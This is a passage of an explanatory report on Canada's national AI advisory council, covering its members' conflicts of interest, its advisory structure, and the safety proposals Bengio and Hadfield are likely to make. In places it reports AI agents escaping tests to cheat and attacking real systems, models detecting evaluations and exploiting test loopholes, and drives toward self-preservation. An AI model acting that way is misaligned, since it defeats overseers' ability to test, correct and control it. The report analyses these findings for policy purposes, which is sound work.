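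Pichette's three main proposals were more commercial. Canada should announce that it aims to become the world's lowest-cost provider of safe data centres for countries concerned about AI and data sovereignty. It should declare and support national AI champions, such as Cohere, a Toronto company that develops large language models. And it should reform pension funds so that they invest at least 5 percent of their assets in Canadian technology priorities and next-generation industries. This quota would presumably apply to CPP Investments, whose head, Graham, now sits on the council with Pichette.

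Neither of BetaKit's summaries includes a proposal for making AI models safer. The word "safe" in Pichette's first proposal describes the data centres. But the summaries give only a few points from each submission, and the government had asked both men to write about scaling companies and attracting investment.

Only two council members, Bengio and Hadfield, sat on the task force. The other nine members' jobs are a poor guide to their opinions, as the task force's recommendations show. According to BetaKit's summary, Sam Ramadori, co-president of the safety nonprofit LawZero, did not ask for strict rules but recommended a coalition of middle powers to pool money and computing, an investment fund for AI with military as well as civilian uses, and a few large bets on local businesses. Mary Wells, an engineering dean, asked for an independent regulator.

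### Interests in the outcome

At least seven members lead, founded or have invested in organizations that could gain from federal AI policy: Agrawal, Bengio, Fidler, Jacobs, Pichette, Pisano and Zatlyn. These interests matter because the council's mandate includes "fostering national champions", and some members have backed companies that could become champions. Such interests are hard to avoid on an expert panel, since people who know an industry well usually work in it.

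Cohere is the clearest case. In October 2026 the federal government announced that it would invest up to $1.6 billion in the company, according to *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026). The money is part of a planned $7 billion financing round that values Cohere at $35.7 billion. Ottawa could therefore supply about 23 percent of the round, more than three times the $500 million equity fund in the AI for All strategy.

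As a partner at Inovia Capital, a Montréal venture capital firm, Pichette led its investment in Cohere, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency*. He sat on Cohere's board from 2025 until September 2026, according to Morrison (2026), in *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1 a year*. While on the board, he urged the government to make Cohere a national champion.

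Members of Parliament questioned Pichette about this on 19 November. McIntyre reported that Pichette said he had known over the summer, before taking the government job, that Cohere and Ottawa were discussing an investment. He said he had since left the board, had no contact with the company, and had played no part in Inovia's latest investment. His Inovia holdings would go into a blind trust "in the coming weeks", where an independent trustee would manage them without telling him what the trust held. The agency's chief operating officer would make any decisions involving Cohere.

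These steps deal with the most direct conflict, a decision by Pichette to buy from Cohere, but they leave some gaps. Eleven weeks after the appointment, the trust was not yet in place. Even a working trust is blind only after the trustee has had time to sell, because until then the owner has a good idea of what it holds. The chief operating officer presumably reports to Pichette. The council can also help Cohere without mentioning it, such as by advising Ottawa to spend more on champions in general.

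Jacobs has a similar interest through Radical Ventures, which he still runs. The firm invested early in Cohere and in Waabi, a Canadian self-driving vehicle company, and is raising a US$4 billion fund, according to Hemmadi. Agrawal's Intrepid Growth Partners has raised US$525 million for its first AI fund. Fidler runs an AI startup that could qualify for support under the strategy.

Institutes that depend on public money have interests too. BetaKit has reported that Mila, which Pisano heads and Bengio founded, has been negotiating new federal funding. Bengio's organization LawZero also receives public money and could benefit if the council recommended more spending on safety research. That would not make the recommendation wrong, just as Pichette's stake did not make Cohere a bad choice, but the same standard should apply to both interests.

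The effect of a financial interest on someone's position on safety is also hard to predict. An investor in Cohere might oppose a testing rule that delayed the company's next model, but might welcome the rule if it cost foreign rivals more or if customers paid extra for models that had passed the tests.

Coleman (2026), a newsletter writer, is harsher in *They Put the Foxes on the AI Council and Called It Independent*, calling the council "a boardroom" and objecting that it has no workers on it. The membership list supports that objection, since nobody on it represents a union. The task force included Sarah Ryan of the Canadian Union of Public Employees and Natiea Vinson, who heads the First Nations Technology Council, but the new council has no counterpart to either. The government has a separate council on AI and work, so labour can speak there, though not in the same discussions as the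 investors.

Pitfield, who sits on the council, was Carney's principal secretary before becoming a senator, according to The Canadian Press. An adviser the prime minister already trusts may well get things done, but adds little to the council's independence from him.

The government has mostly answered these concerns by asserting that the advice will be independent. When the Conservative MP Gabriel Hardy accused Carney in Parliament of conflicts of interest, including one involving Cohere, Jill McKnight replied for the government that Cohere would create jobs in Canada. In *QP*, an account of that day's Question Period, Smith (2026) thought the opposition was "ginning up" the conflicts. Even so, McKnight's reply did not address the accusation, because a company can create jobs and still present a conflict of interest.

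### Rules on conflicts of interest

The two older federal bodies have written conflict-of-interest rules. ISED's terms of reference for the 2019 Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence require members to avoid "real, potential or apparent conflicts of interest" and to recuse themselves where necessary, with each recusal recorded in the minutes. Individual members serve in a personal capacity and may not represent their firms. Members who hold a seat because of their job may speak for their organizations, but nobody may use the position for anyone's private gain. ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* sets out the same rules for the group that advises on AI risk.

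The new council has no published terms of reference, and the launch announcement did not mention disclosure or recusal. The council may have private rules, and some members have obligations from elsewhere. Pitfield, for example, must follow the Senate's ethics code. But the public cannot tell whether Jacobs would have to leave the room when the council discussed Cohere.

Copying the older rules would help, but they would be awkward to apply. A strict reading of the ban on apparent conflicts would keep Agrawal, Jacobs and Pichette out of any discussion of national champions, and Bengio and Pisano out of any discussion of research funding. Each discussion would lose the members who know most about the subject. The council would lose less expertise if it published all members' interests and let them speak, and readers could then decide how far to discount the advice.

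Under the older rules, ISED prepares meeting summaries that it "could" publish, so a recusal recorded in the minutes may never become public.

### How advice becomes a decision

Canada now has three standing bodies that advise on AI in general, besides the specialized councils on culture and work.

| | National Council on AI | Advisory Council on AI | Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|---|
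| Created | October 2026 | 2019 | February 2025 |
| Advises | The prime minister and the government as a whole | The industry minister and the government | The industry minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Led by | No chair named at launch | Diane Gutiw and Olivier Blais | Yoshua Bengio |
| Main subject | Evolution of AI for All, including adoption, champions, infrastructure and safety | Adoption, research, governance and AI's effects on society | AI risks and how to address them |
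| Meetings | No public schedule | Four to six a year | Every six to eight weeks |
| Staff support | Privy Council Office | ISED | ISED |

The safety group has much more technical expertise in AI risk than the new council. ISED lists ten members, nearly all of them researchers. They include David Duvenaud, who led a team at the AI company Anthropic that tests whether models behave as intended, and Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold AI developers accountable. The group advises on the Canadian AI Safety Institute's priorities, and its work is meant to contribute to "effective regulation". Industry ties are common among its members too. Duvenaud has advised Cohere, and Joelle Pineau, another member, became Cohere's chief AI officer.

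*Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that when the government announced the safety group in March 2025, it also added people from big business to the 2019 council. In effect, a group of researchers advised on risk while a council with more executives advised on growth. The new council advises on both. This helps safety if someone points out the risks before a growth measure is settled, but harms it if members discuss safety only briefly at the end of a meeting about data centres.

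Bengio chairs the safety group, belongs to the 2019 council, and now sits on the new one. The government has announced no formal channel between the bodies, so the safety group's findings may reach the prime minister's council mainly through Bengio. The older bodies need ISED's approval to publish a report, which limits how strongly they can argue a point in public. It is unclear whether the new council needs anyone's approval to publish.

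Once Carney has helped set the agenda and the members have given their advice, ministers decide what to do with it. What happens next depends on the kind of advice:

- If the council recommends that a department use or buy more AI, the government can act under its existing powers. Pichette sits on the council because of his job, and that job includes speeding up AI adoption across the public service and using federal purchasing to support Canadian technology companies.
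- A new program or a bigger grant needs money, so a minister has to win a place for it in a budget.
- A rule that binds private AI developers generally needs a bill, which must pass both houses of Parliament and may then need detailed regulations.

Much safety advice, including any call for mandatory testing, falls into the last and slowest category. The council could therefore be equally persuasive on growth and safety and still change growth policy first. Membership adds to the imbalance, because the only seat tied to a particular job went to the head of the agency responsible for AI adoption in government, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute has no such seat.

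The government can act more quickly on safety by giving the institute more money, without a new law, or by refusing to buy any model that has not passed certain tests. Pichette's agency would carry out the second measure. Hislop (2026), in *Carney names AI council to advance Canada's AI strategy*, notes that the agency plans to bring in private-sector specialists to help public servants assess new technologies as well as buy them. A test that companies must pass to win federal contracts could influence the wider market, though a foreign company that does little business with Ottawa could ignore it.

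### What happened to the task force's safety advice

The 2025 task force offers some evidence of how the government treats safety advice. Solomon first named 26 members, whom BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force* lists by theme. Ten worked on adoption, commercialization, or scaling companies and attracting investment. Three worked on safe AI and public trust, including Pineau of Cohere.

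Teresa Scassa, the law professor who called the membership skewed towards industry, later wrote in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that so few members knew about governance or regulation that one could think the strategy would cover everything except those subjects. More than 150 people and organizations signed an open letter asking Solomon to extend the consultation and make the task force more equitable, according to *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, an opinion piece in BetaKit.

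When Solomon announced the members, he said the group was balanced in "all sorts of ways", including by region. He did not expect applause for the list, "because it ain't going to be perfect", and said the aim was to be effective and open. The government partly met that aim by publishing every submission. It also added two members, Ryan of the public employees' union and Doyin Adeyemi of the University of Toronto. Adeyemi later made some of the firmest safety proposals.

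BetaKit's summaries make it possible to compare several safety proposals with the strategy that followed.

Taylor Owen, who directs a centre on media, technology and democracy, wanted online harms legislation to cover AI platforms, with a new Digital Safety Commission to receive complaints and investigate. Owen also wanted privacy law to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to require human review of important automated decisions. The strategy follows the general direction of this advice by promising new laws on both online safety and privacy. But Trudeau's government had already tried to pass laws on both subjects, and Carney's might well have done the same without Owen.

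Shelly Bruce of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, wanted the government to add security to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's responsibilities. The strategy enlarges the institute, which meets her request only partly at best, because a larger institute doesn't necessarily have broader responsibilities.

Wells proposed sorting AI uses by risk, with "red lines" where the danger is too severe or too poorly understood to allow AI at all. Wells also wanted a human to oversee AI agents doing critical work, and an independent regulator, ombudsman or commissioner to monitor the government's use of AI. Adeyemi separately proposed "no go areas" for high-risk AI. Both took the European Union's AI Act as a model. The main programs in the strategy's six pillars include neither the bans nor the independent regulator.

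The strategy more closely reflects the growth proposals of the two task force members who now sit on the council. Its "missions" resemble Agrawal's moonshots and begin with health care, one of the fields he suggested. Its support for champions and for large data centres under Canadian control resembles two of Pichette's three proposals, and Ottawa has since decided to invest in the company Pichette named. Only his third proposal, the pension quota, has no obvious counterpart.

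This record does not prove that the two men had special influence. Many others on the task force also asked the government to name champions, buy Canadian AI and build computing capacity, and the government may have wanted to do so anyway. Solomon was already wary of regulation, so Wells and Adeyemi were asking him to change his approach, while Agrawal and Pichette were mostly telling him to pursue it faster.

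The task force's composition may still have mattered by affecting which ideas came up most often. ISED used AI models from four companies, including Cohere, to find common themes in the submissions, and had people check the results. This method favours whatever most members say. If ten members write about growing companies and three about safety, support for champions will look like a consensus and a call for red lines like one person's opinion, however well argued.

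The members also disagreed about priorities. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser at ISED, read some of the submissions and found that they often agreed on the problems but not on the solutions. One disagreement was over whether to move fast or take time to build trust, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. The government could choose among them, but because it had published the submissions, anyone could see what advice it had rejected. If the new council is divided in the same way and its advice stays private, Carney could follow either side and still say that he had listened to the experts.

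## What safety advice can be expected from Bengio and Hadfield?

Bengio will probably advise the government to make developers prove that a frontier AI system is safe before they train or release it. Hadfield will probably recommend a register of the most advanced models and government-licensed private regulators to oversee AI companies. These are inferences from their public record, since the council has published no advice. Bengio's advice is easier to predict because he made his demands at the United Nations nine days before Carney announced the council. Hadfield's best-known proposals date from 2023 or earlier, and she may have revised them since.

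### What Bengio has asked governments to do

Bengio has kept campaigning since he joined the council. In October 2026, he and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In their open letter, they also urged that the public be told about AI breaches. Carney had signed a 20-country statement in September that proposed exploring such an international institution (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On this point, Bengio would be pressing Carney to go further in a direction the prime minister has already taken.

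Bengio gave a fuller list of demands on 23 September, when he addressed the UN Security Council. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the same meeting. It was the Security Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. The published text, Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, names three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. His main demands were these:

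- No company or country should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm, and developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy.
- Governments should license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.
- Developers should have to carry liability insurance.
- Developers should monitor and report all security incidents, under a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism.

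The first demand puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may not release a model if nobody can tell whether it is dangerous. Most current rules allow such a release. The check before training is more unusual. It makes sense if a system can do damage before anyone sells it, and some of the incidents of summer 2026 began in companies' own tests.

Insurance would make developers pay for risk in advance, since an insurer would presumably charge more for a carelessly tested model. It works less well for the worst cases, because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too.

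Bengio has also supported a ban on developing superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for the ban from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The statement doesn't specify how to judge either condition, such as what share of scientists makes a consensus, so a government that adopted the ban would have to decide when to lift it.

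Bengio's UN demand is based on a system's potential harm rather than its intelligence, so it could cover models well short of superintelligence. Canada could not enforce either rule on foreign developers by itself, so on the council he is more likely to present a ban as an aim for Canadian diplomacy than as a Canadian bill. That would fit a September interview in which he called for treaties and compared the guardrails AI needs to nuclear arms controls, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

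Some of Bengio's advice will support growth rather than restraint. In *AI's Power, Pitfalls and Potential*, a podcast by the bank RBC recorded before the government launched AI for All, he said that Canada and its allies together had enough capital, people and energy to compete in AI, and that they should do so. He wanted Canadian AI companies to grow "without selling out". Ramadori, his colleague at LawZero, had told the 2025 task force much the same. Bengio may well agree with the investors on the council about sovereignty and national champions.

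### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence written by more than 100 experts and backed by more than 30 countries and international organizations. The second edition, published in February 2026, makes no specific policy recommendations, but it is the best guide to the evidence he is likely to present to the council.

The experts found that AI's abilities were rising quickly but unevenly. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some tasks that look simple. Several companies had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Twelve companies had published or updated plans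 for managing the risks of frontier models, but most such measures were still voluntary.

The most important finding for Bengio's proposals is that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and more often exploited loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every test a licensing body sets. Bengio's demand that developers prove their systems safe is therefore harder to meet than it sounds, and a regulator that applied it literally might not approve any system.

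The experts made more cautious claims about loss of control than Bengio, their chair, has made since. They wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed about how likely it was. Seven months later Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". The summer's incidents may justify the change. But Bengio's speech gave only his own views, so ministers should not assume that the large group of experts behind the report endorses his proposals.

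The experts also described an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before the evidence is clear may impose useless or harmful rules, while one that waits may act too late. Bengio would rather risk acting early. In his UN speech, he concedes that the future is "uncertain and debated" but argues that the possible harm is severe enough to justify acting.

### How Scientist AI would work

If tests can't show that a model is safe, one alternative is to build models that have no reason to cheat. LawZero is developing a design with this aim, called Scientist AI.

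The design follows from Bengio's account of why today's AI agents misbehave. In September, his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced the problem to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and people write in pursuit of goals. Developers then train the models by trial and error, rewarding actions that complete tasks or please human raters. A system trained this way acts as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. Staying switched on and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a capable system may do both without being asked.

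Scientist AI would predict and explain without pursuing goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a design that works roughly as follows:

1. Software labels the training data. If a brochure describes a drug as safe, the system records only that the manufacturer made the claim. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
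2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given all the evidence. For the brochure, it has to consider whether the drug really is safe as one possible reason why the manufacturer said so.
3. Developers score the Predictor only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data. They never reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers, so training gives it no reason to steer events.
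4. For harder questions, a second model, the Explainer, proposes intermediate steps. The Predictor estimates the probability of each, and people can inspect the chain of reasoning.
5. When an AI agent proposes an action, ordinary software asks the Predictor how likely the action is to cause specified harms. If the answer is above a threshold, the software blocks the action and can switch to a safer fallback.

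The Predictor can forecast what a liar or a thief will do without lying or stealing itself, much as a criminologist can. Any goals in the overall system would be in ordinary software that people can audit.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent at a clinic proposes deleting 4,000 old patient files to free up storage. All the numbers here are invented. The Predictor finds two explanations that fit the evidence. There is a 96 percent chance that the files are duplicates, in which case deleting them has a 0.1 percent chance of harming a patient. There is a 4 percent chance that they are the only copies, in which case the chance of harm is 50 percent. Overall:

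P(harm if deleted) = 0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.5 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percent.

Nearly all of that risk comes from the unlikely explanation. A system that acted only on the most likely explanation would estimate the risk at 0.1 percent and delete the files.

In an earlier version of the design, from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the guardrail could simply compare the probability of harm with a fixed limit. With a limit of 1 percent, it would block the deletion. The 2026 version compares acting with not acting, using odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If leaving the files alone carries a 0.1 percent risk, then:

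- odds of harm if deleted: 0.021 / 0.979 ≈ 0.0214
- odds of harm if left alone: 0.001 / 0.999 ≈ 0.0010

Deleting the files multiplies the odds of harm by about 21. Bengio and colleagues set the limit on the logarithm of this ratio, which is about 3.1 here. If the clinic tolerates at most a tenfold increase, the limit is about 2.3, so the guardrail blocks the action.

The agent might then look for a backup and find one. If the chance that these are the only copies falls to 0.4 percent, the risk of harm from deleting them falls to 0.3 percent. The odds of harm are then only about three times what they would be if the agent left the files alone, so the action goes ahead. A good guardrail would thus reward checking first, while slowing the agent only slightly.

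Even if every estimate is right, small risks add up. An agent that took 100 independent actions, each with a 0.3 percent chance of harm, would have about a 26 percent chance of causing harm at least once. Somebody also has to choose the limit on acceptable risk. A clinic, a bank and a power station would reasonably choose different limits, and a company that profits from speed might choose badly. Bengio could therefore end up advising the government on who sets the limit as well as on who builds the guardrail.

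### Results so far

An early experiment shows how much the threshold matters. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among options with uncertain rewards, where a bad choice could kill it. One guardrail "cheated" by using the true probability of harm. Another averaged over possible explanations, as in the clinic example. With a strict threshold, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no deaths and the averaging one allowed none. With a looser threshold, the averaging guardrail let the agent die often. At a threshold of 10 percent, even the cheating guardrail had a high death rate, because the threshold permitted large risks.

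The researchers also tried a more cautious guardrail, which used the highest estimate of harm among the explanations it treated as plausible. Its performance depended heavily on how many explanations were included. With too few, it usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions.

The 2026 paper adds a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training scores, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in ten million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

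Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger consistently across many questions to help a harmful plan along, and nothing in its training rewards that. This is plausible, but the guarantee depends on its assumptions. It also does not cover mistakes caused by missing data, deliberate misuse, hidden instructions in a query, or agents built on top of the Predictor. Everything else depends on the labelling step, which is still a list of requirements rather than a finished algorithm.

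Neither result shows that the guardrail can police a frontier agent in real use. In July, LawZero had about 40 staff and no settled product, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Bengio told RBC that his team could do the research for a tiny fraction of what companies spend to train a single model, because it can adapt models that others have released.

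Bengio said in January that he was "very confident" that developers could build AI without hidden goals, though he admitted that few researchers who work on catastrophic risk share his optimism (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). *AI Safety* (2026) takes a more modest view, treating Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. A government that took this view would fund the research but write rules without waiting for it.

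### Do the risks justify this advice?

Some prominent researchers think the danger Bengio's advice addresses is unlikely or distant. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks, Goldman reports. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate. They said evolution gave people and other animals a drive to survive, but engineers don't need to build one into a machine.

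Bengio answers that imitation and trial-and-error training can produce the drive even if nobody intends it. But he agrees with more of LeCun's argument than their public disagreement suggests, because his Scientist AI proposal can work only if intelligence and drives are separable. He and LeCun differ mainly on whether the industry's current methods keep intelligence and drives separate, and experiments can help settle that.

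The quality of those experiments is disputed. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes, lacked proper controls and described behaviour in human terms that the evidence did not support. A model that blackmails an engineer in a fictional scenario may only be continuing the story.

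In reply to the complaint about language, Bengio writes that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism, as when someone says a plant seeks sunlight, and that his argument concerns only what systems do and how developers trained them. He can also now point to events outside the laboratory. He tells people who suspect that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt that independent experts have confirmed the behaviour.

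The incidents of 2026 strengthen some parts of Bengio's case more than others. They show that AI agents can break out of a test and attack real systems against instructions. By Bengio's own account, however, the agents escaped to cheat on tasks people had assigned them. This is good evidence that agents can be reckless in pursuing a task, but much weaker evidence that AI systems want to survive or gain power. Reporting rules and better containment would help with recklessness even if Bengio is wrong about survival and power.

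Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to take decades to transform society because people and institutions change slowly, and they think this leaves time to correct mistakes. They oppose restricting who may build powerful AI because they think this would concentrate it in a few hands and make society more fragile. They would rather governments invest in resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm.

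Bengio shares the concern about concentration, and told RBC he would prefer governments to build advanced AI together as a public good. But his licensing proposal could increase concentration, because large companies can afford the paperwork and small ones may not. His argument about timing is stronger than Narayanan and Kapoor's in one respect, because slow adoption does not protect anyone from a system that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Slow adoption does give more time to deal with harms from everyday use, and for those harms their preference for resilience seems sound.

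### Hadfield on registering advanced models

Hadfield's central concern is that governments lack the institutions to govern AI, whatever the probability of catastrophe. Her research covers legal and technical systems for regulating AI, and AI that responds to human norms, according to Dino (2026), in *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation*. She advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023 and is now a part-time visiting researcher at Google. Because Google is a frontier developer, she should disclose this role when the council discusses rules for such companies.

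Her more recent work looks at AI agents. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh ask what institutions markets will need once software can negotiate, buy and sell with little supervision. If an agent breaks a contract, for example, the other party needs to know whom to sue. Hadfield may therefore raise questions of identity and liability that Bengio hardly mentions in his speeches.

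In 2023 Hadfield argued for a national registry of large AI models, in an article with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under the proposal, developers of the most advanced models would give the government confidential information about how they built them and what the models can do. Governments already register companies and cars, but without a registry for AI, officials learn about models mainly from what companies choose to publish. Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, now sits on the board of Bengio's LawZero, which suggests that the two council members' circles overlap.

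Registration is much milder than Bengio's licence, because a developer has to describe its model but not prove it safe. Only a few companies build such models, so the paperwork would fall on firms that can afford it. The weakness is the difficulty of deciding which models must be registered. A threshold based on computing power would go out of date as developers learned to build equally capable models with less of it, while one based on capability would depend on tests that models can sometimes detect. A register would also make licensing easier to introduce later, which Bengio would welcome, though some companies would fear it.

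### Hadfield on regulatory markets

Hadfield's most original proposal is the regulatory market. She developed it with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and they set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that officials lack the knowledge to write good technical rules for AI and cannot keep up with its development, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. They would divide the work in this way:

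1. The government decides what outcomes it requires, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. Every company covered by the scheme has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
4. The regulators compete to secure the required outcomes at the lowest cost and with the least trouble for their clients.
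5. The government audits the regulators, and can suspend or revoke the licence of one that falls short.

Suppose the government required that AI agents that pay invoices make no more than one wrong payment in 100,000. One regulator might require a person to approve every large payment, while another might supply software that watches for unusual ones. If both met the standard, firms would choose the cheaper option, and officials would not have to decide which technique was better. A Scientist AI guardrail could be one of the products offered.

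The obvious danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Here the companies choose and pay their regulators, so a lenient one could attract more business. Under a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

Hadfield and Clark accept that capture is a risk. Under their proposal, the government would oversee the private regulators, and one caught being lenient would lose its licence and therefore its whole business. Public regulators can be captured too, and a captured public body has no competitor to take over its work.

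This reply is convincing for an industry with thousands of firms, but less so for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. A private regulator might depend on one or two of them for most of its income. If only two regulators had the necessary expertise, the government would hesitate to close either. More than 100 researchers and practitioners set a stricter standard for a related role in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators who work inside AI companies to have no other significant business with them and to accept no payment that depends on the findings. A government could come closer to that standard by collecting the fees and assigning the regulators itself, but it would lose much of the competition that makes the proposal attractive.

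The scheme also needs measurable outcomes. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that independent auditors already struggle because AI systems change faster than the methods for evaluating them. But Hadfield and Clark argue that officials can judge results more easily than they can prescribe techniques, and that competition would give regulators a reason to invent better methods.

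They are probably right about common harms, such as wrong payments, but catastrophes are too rare for the government to judge regulators by counting them. Even if the yearly risk were as high as 5 percent, there would be about a 60 percent chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe, so the government would learn very little from a decade without one about which regulators were good. It would have to rely on substitutes such as near misses and test results, which brings back the problem of models that behave differently under test. Regulatory markets therefore look better suited to everyday business use than to the dangers that worry Bengio most.

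The two members' proposals could still fit together. Bengio wants independent experts to examine frontier systems, and Hadfield offers a way to organize and pay for such experts. They might disagree about how independent an examiner can be when the developer pays for the examination, since Bengio told the Security Council that science needs "true" independence from the companies.

### Three kinds of advice

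The advice the two are likely to give falls into three kinds. All the entries are inferences from their public record.

| Kind of advice | Bengio | Hadfield | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for frontier developers | Licences, proof of safety before training and release, liability insurance, incident reports | A register of advanced models, oversight by licensed private regulators | Strong for Bengio; moderate for Hadfield, whose proposals are older |
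| Conditions on use by businesses and government | Independent guardrails on AI agents in sensitive work | Required outcomes, clear liability for what agents do | Moderate for Hadfield; weaker for Bengio, who has mostly addressed developers |
| Public research | AI that is safe by design, developed with allied governments as a public good | Better ways to measure whether regulation works | Strong for Bengio; weak for Hadfield |

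Hadfield's register is an easier first step in regulating developers than Bengio's licences. Canada could adopt it without settling how dangerous frontier AI is, and it would collect much of the information officials would need to run a licensing system.

Bengio may find the most common ground with the council's investors and executives on conditions on use. He told RBC that reliability has "real commercial value", because a bank cannot safely give an AI agent access to its systems if the agent sometimes cheats or obeys instructions hidden in an email. He has not proposed that Canada require guardrails on such agents, but that would be a small extension of his argument. The government could start by requiring them for the agents it buys.

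Public research will probably meet the least resistance, because it restricts nobody and fits the government's hope of exporting safe AI. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the two governments have already committed that sum to LawZero. But Bengio does not consider research a substitute for rules. He told Fortune that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands, and a guardrail protects nobody if developers can leave it out.

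## What has the government already committed to AI safety?

Since June 2026 the federal government has promised up to $200 million in new money for AI safety, with $50 million going to the Canadian AI Safety Institute and up to $150 million to LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit. It has also introduced bills on privacy and online safety, but neither appears to require developers of frontier models to test them before release or to report dangerous incidents. No federal law in force requires either step. But Carney has signed an international call for mandatory testing, and he and Solomon are promoting a global stability board for AI, which did not yet exist in early December.

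### The safety institute's share of the strategy

Riehl (2026) reports that Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending. The amounts that ISED describes as new investments total slightly more, at $2.36 billion.

| Spending line | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund, which makes computing cheaper for smaller firms | $700 million | 29.7% |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, for adoption and commercialization | $500 million | 21.2% |
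| Canadian Tech Growth Fund, for promising AI companies | $500 million | 21.2% |
| First AI mission, on health | $200 million | 8.5% |
| Commercialization programs at the national AI institutes | $130 million | 5.5% |
| Health Sector Data Space, which links health data | $100 million | 4.2% |
| VITAL, a platform for hospital data | $100 million | 4.2% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | 2.1% |
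| Creative Technology Program, for artists who use AI | $50 million | 2.1% |
| CanCode, which teaches digital skills to children | $30 million | 1.3% |
| **Total** | **$2.36 billion** | **100%** |

This total excludes money that ISED attributes to earlier decisions, such as more than $2 billion for computing and $1.75 billion to stimulate venture capital. It also excludes promises with no dollar figure, including the public supercomputer.

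The safety institute and the three national AI institutes (Mila, Amii and Vector) receive over $200 million between them, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). Most of that presumably comes from the $130 million for turning research into companies, which is growth spending rather than safety spending.

The 2 percent share is a poor measure of how much the government cares about safety relative to growth, because computers and equity stakes are expensive, while rules cost a government little and companies bear most of the cost of complying. Similarly, a city that cares about safety still spends far more on buildings than on building inspectors. ISED also lists several protective measures without giving dollar amounts, including certification, technical standards and research on cyber defence.

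The government launched the safety institute in 2024 with $50 million over five years, and the new $50 million doubles its funding. ISED gives no period for the new money. If it also covers five years, the institute will have about $20 million a year while the two grants overlap. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per specialist, that would employ 100 people and leave nothing for computing. A team that size could examine a few frontier models closely, but it could not check every AI product that Canadian businesses would be using if adoption reached 60 percent.

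### LawZero and the spending since June

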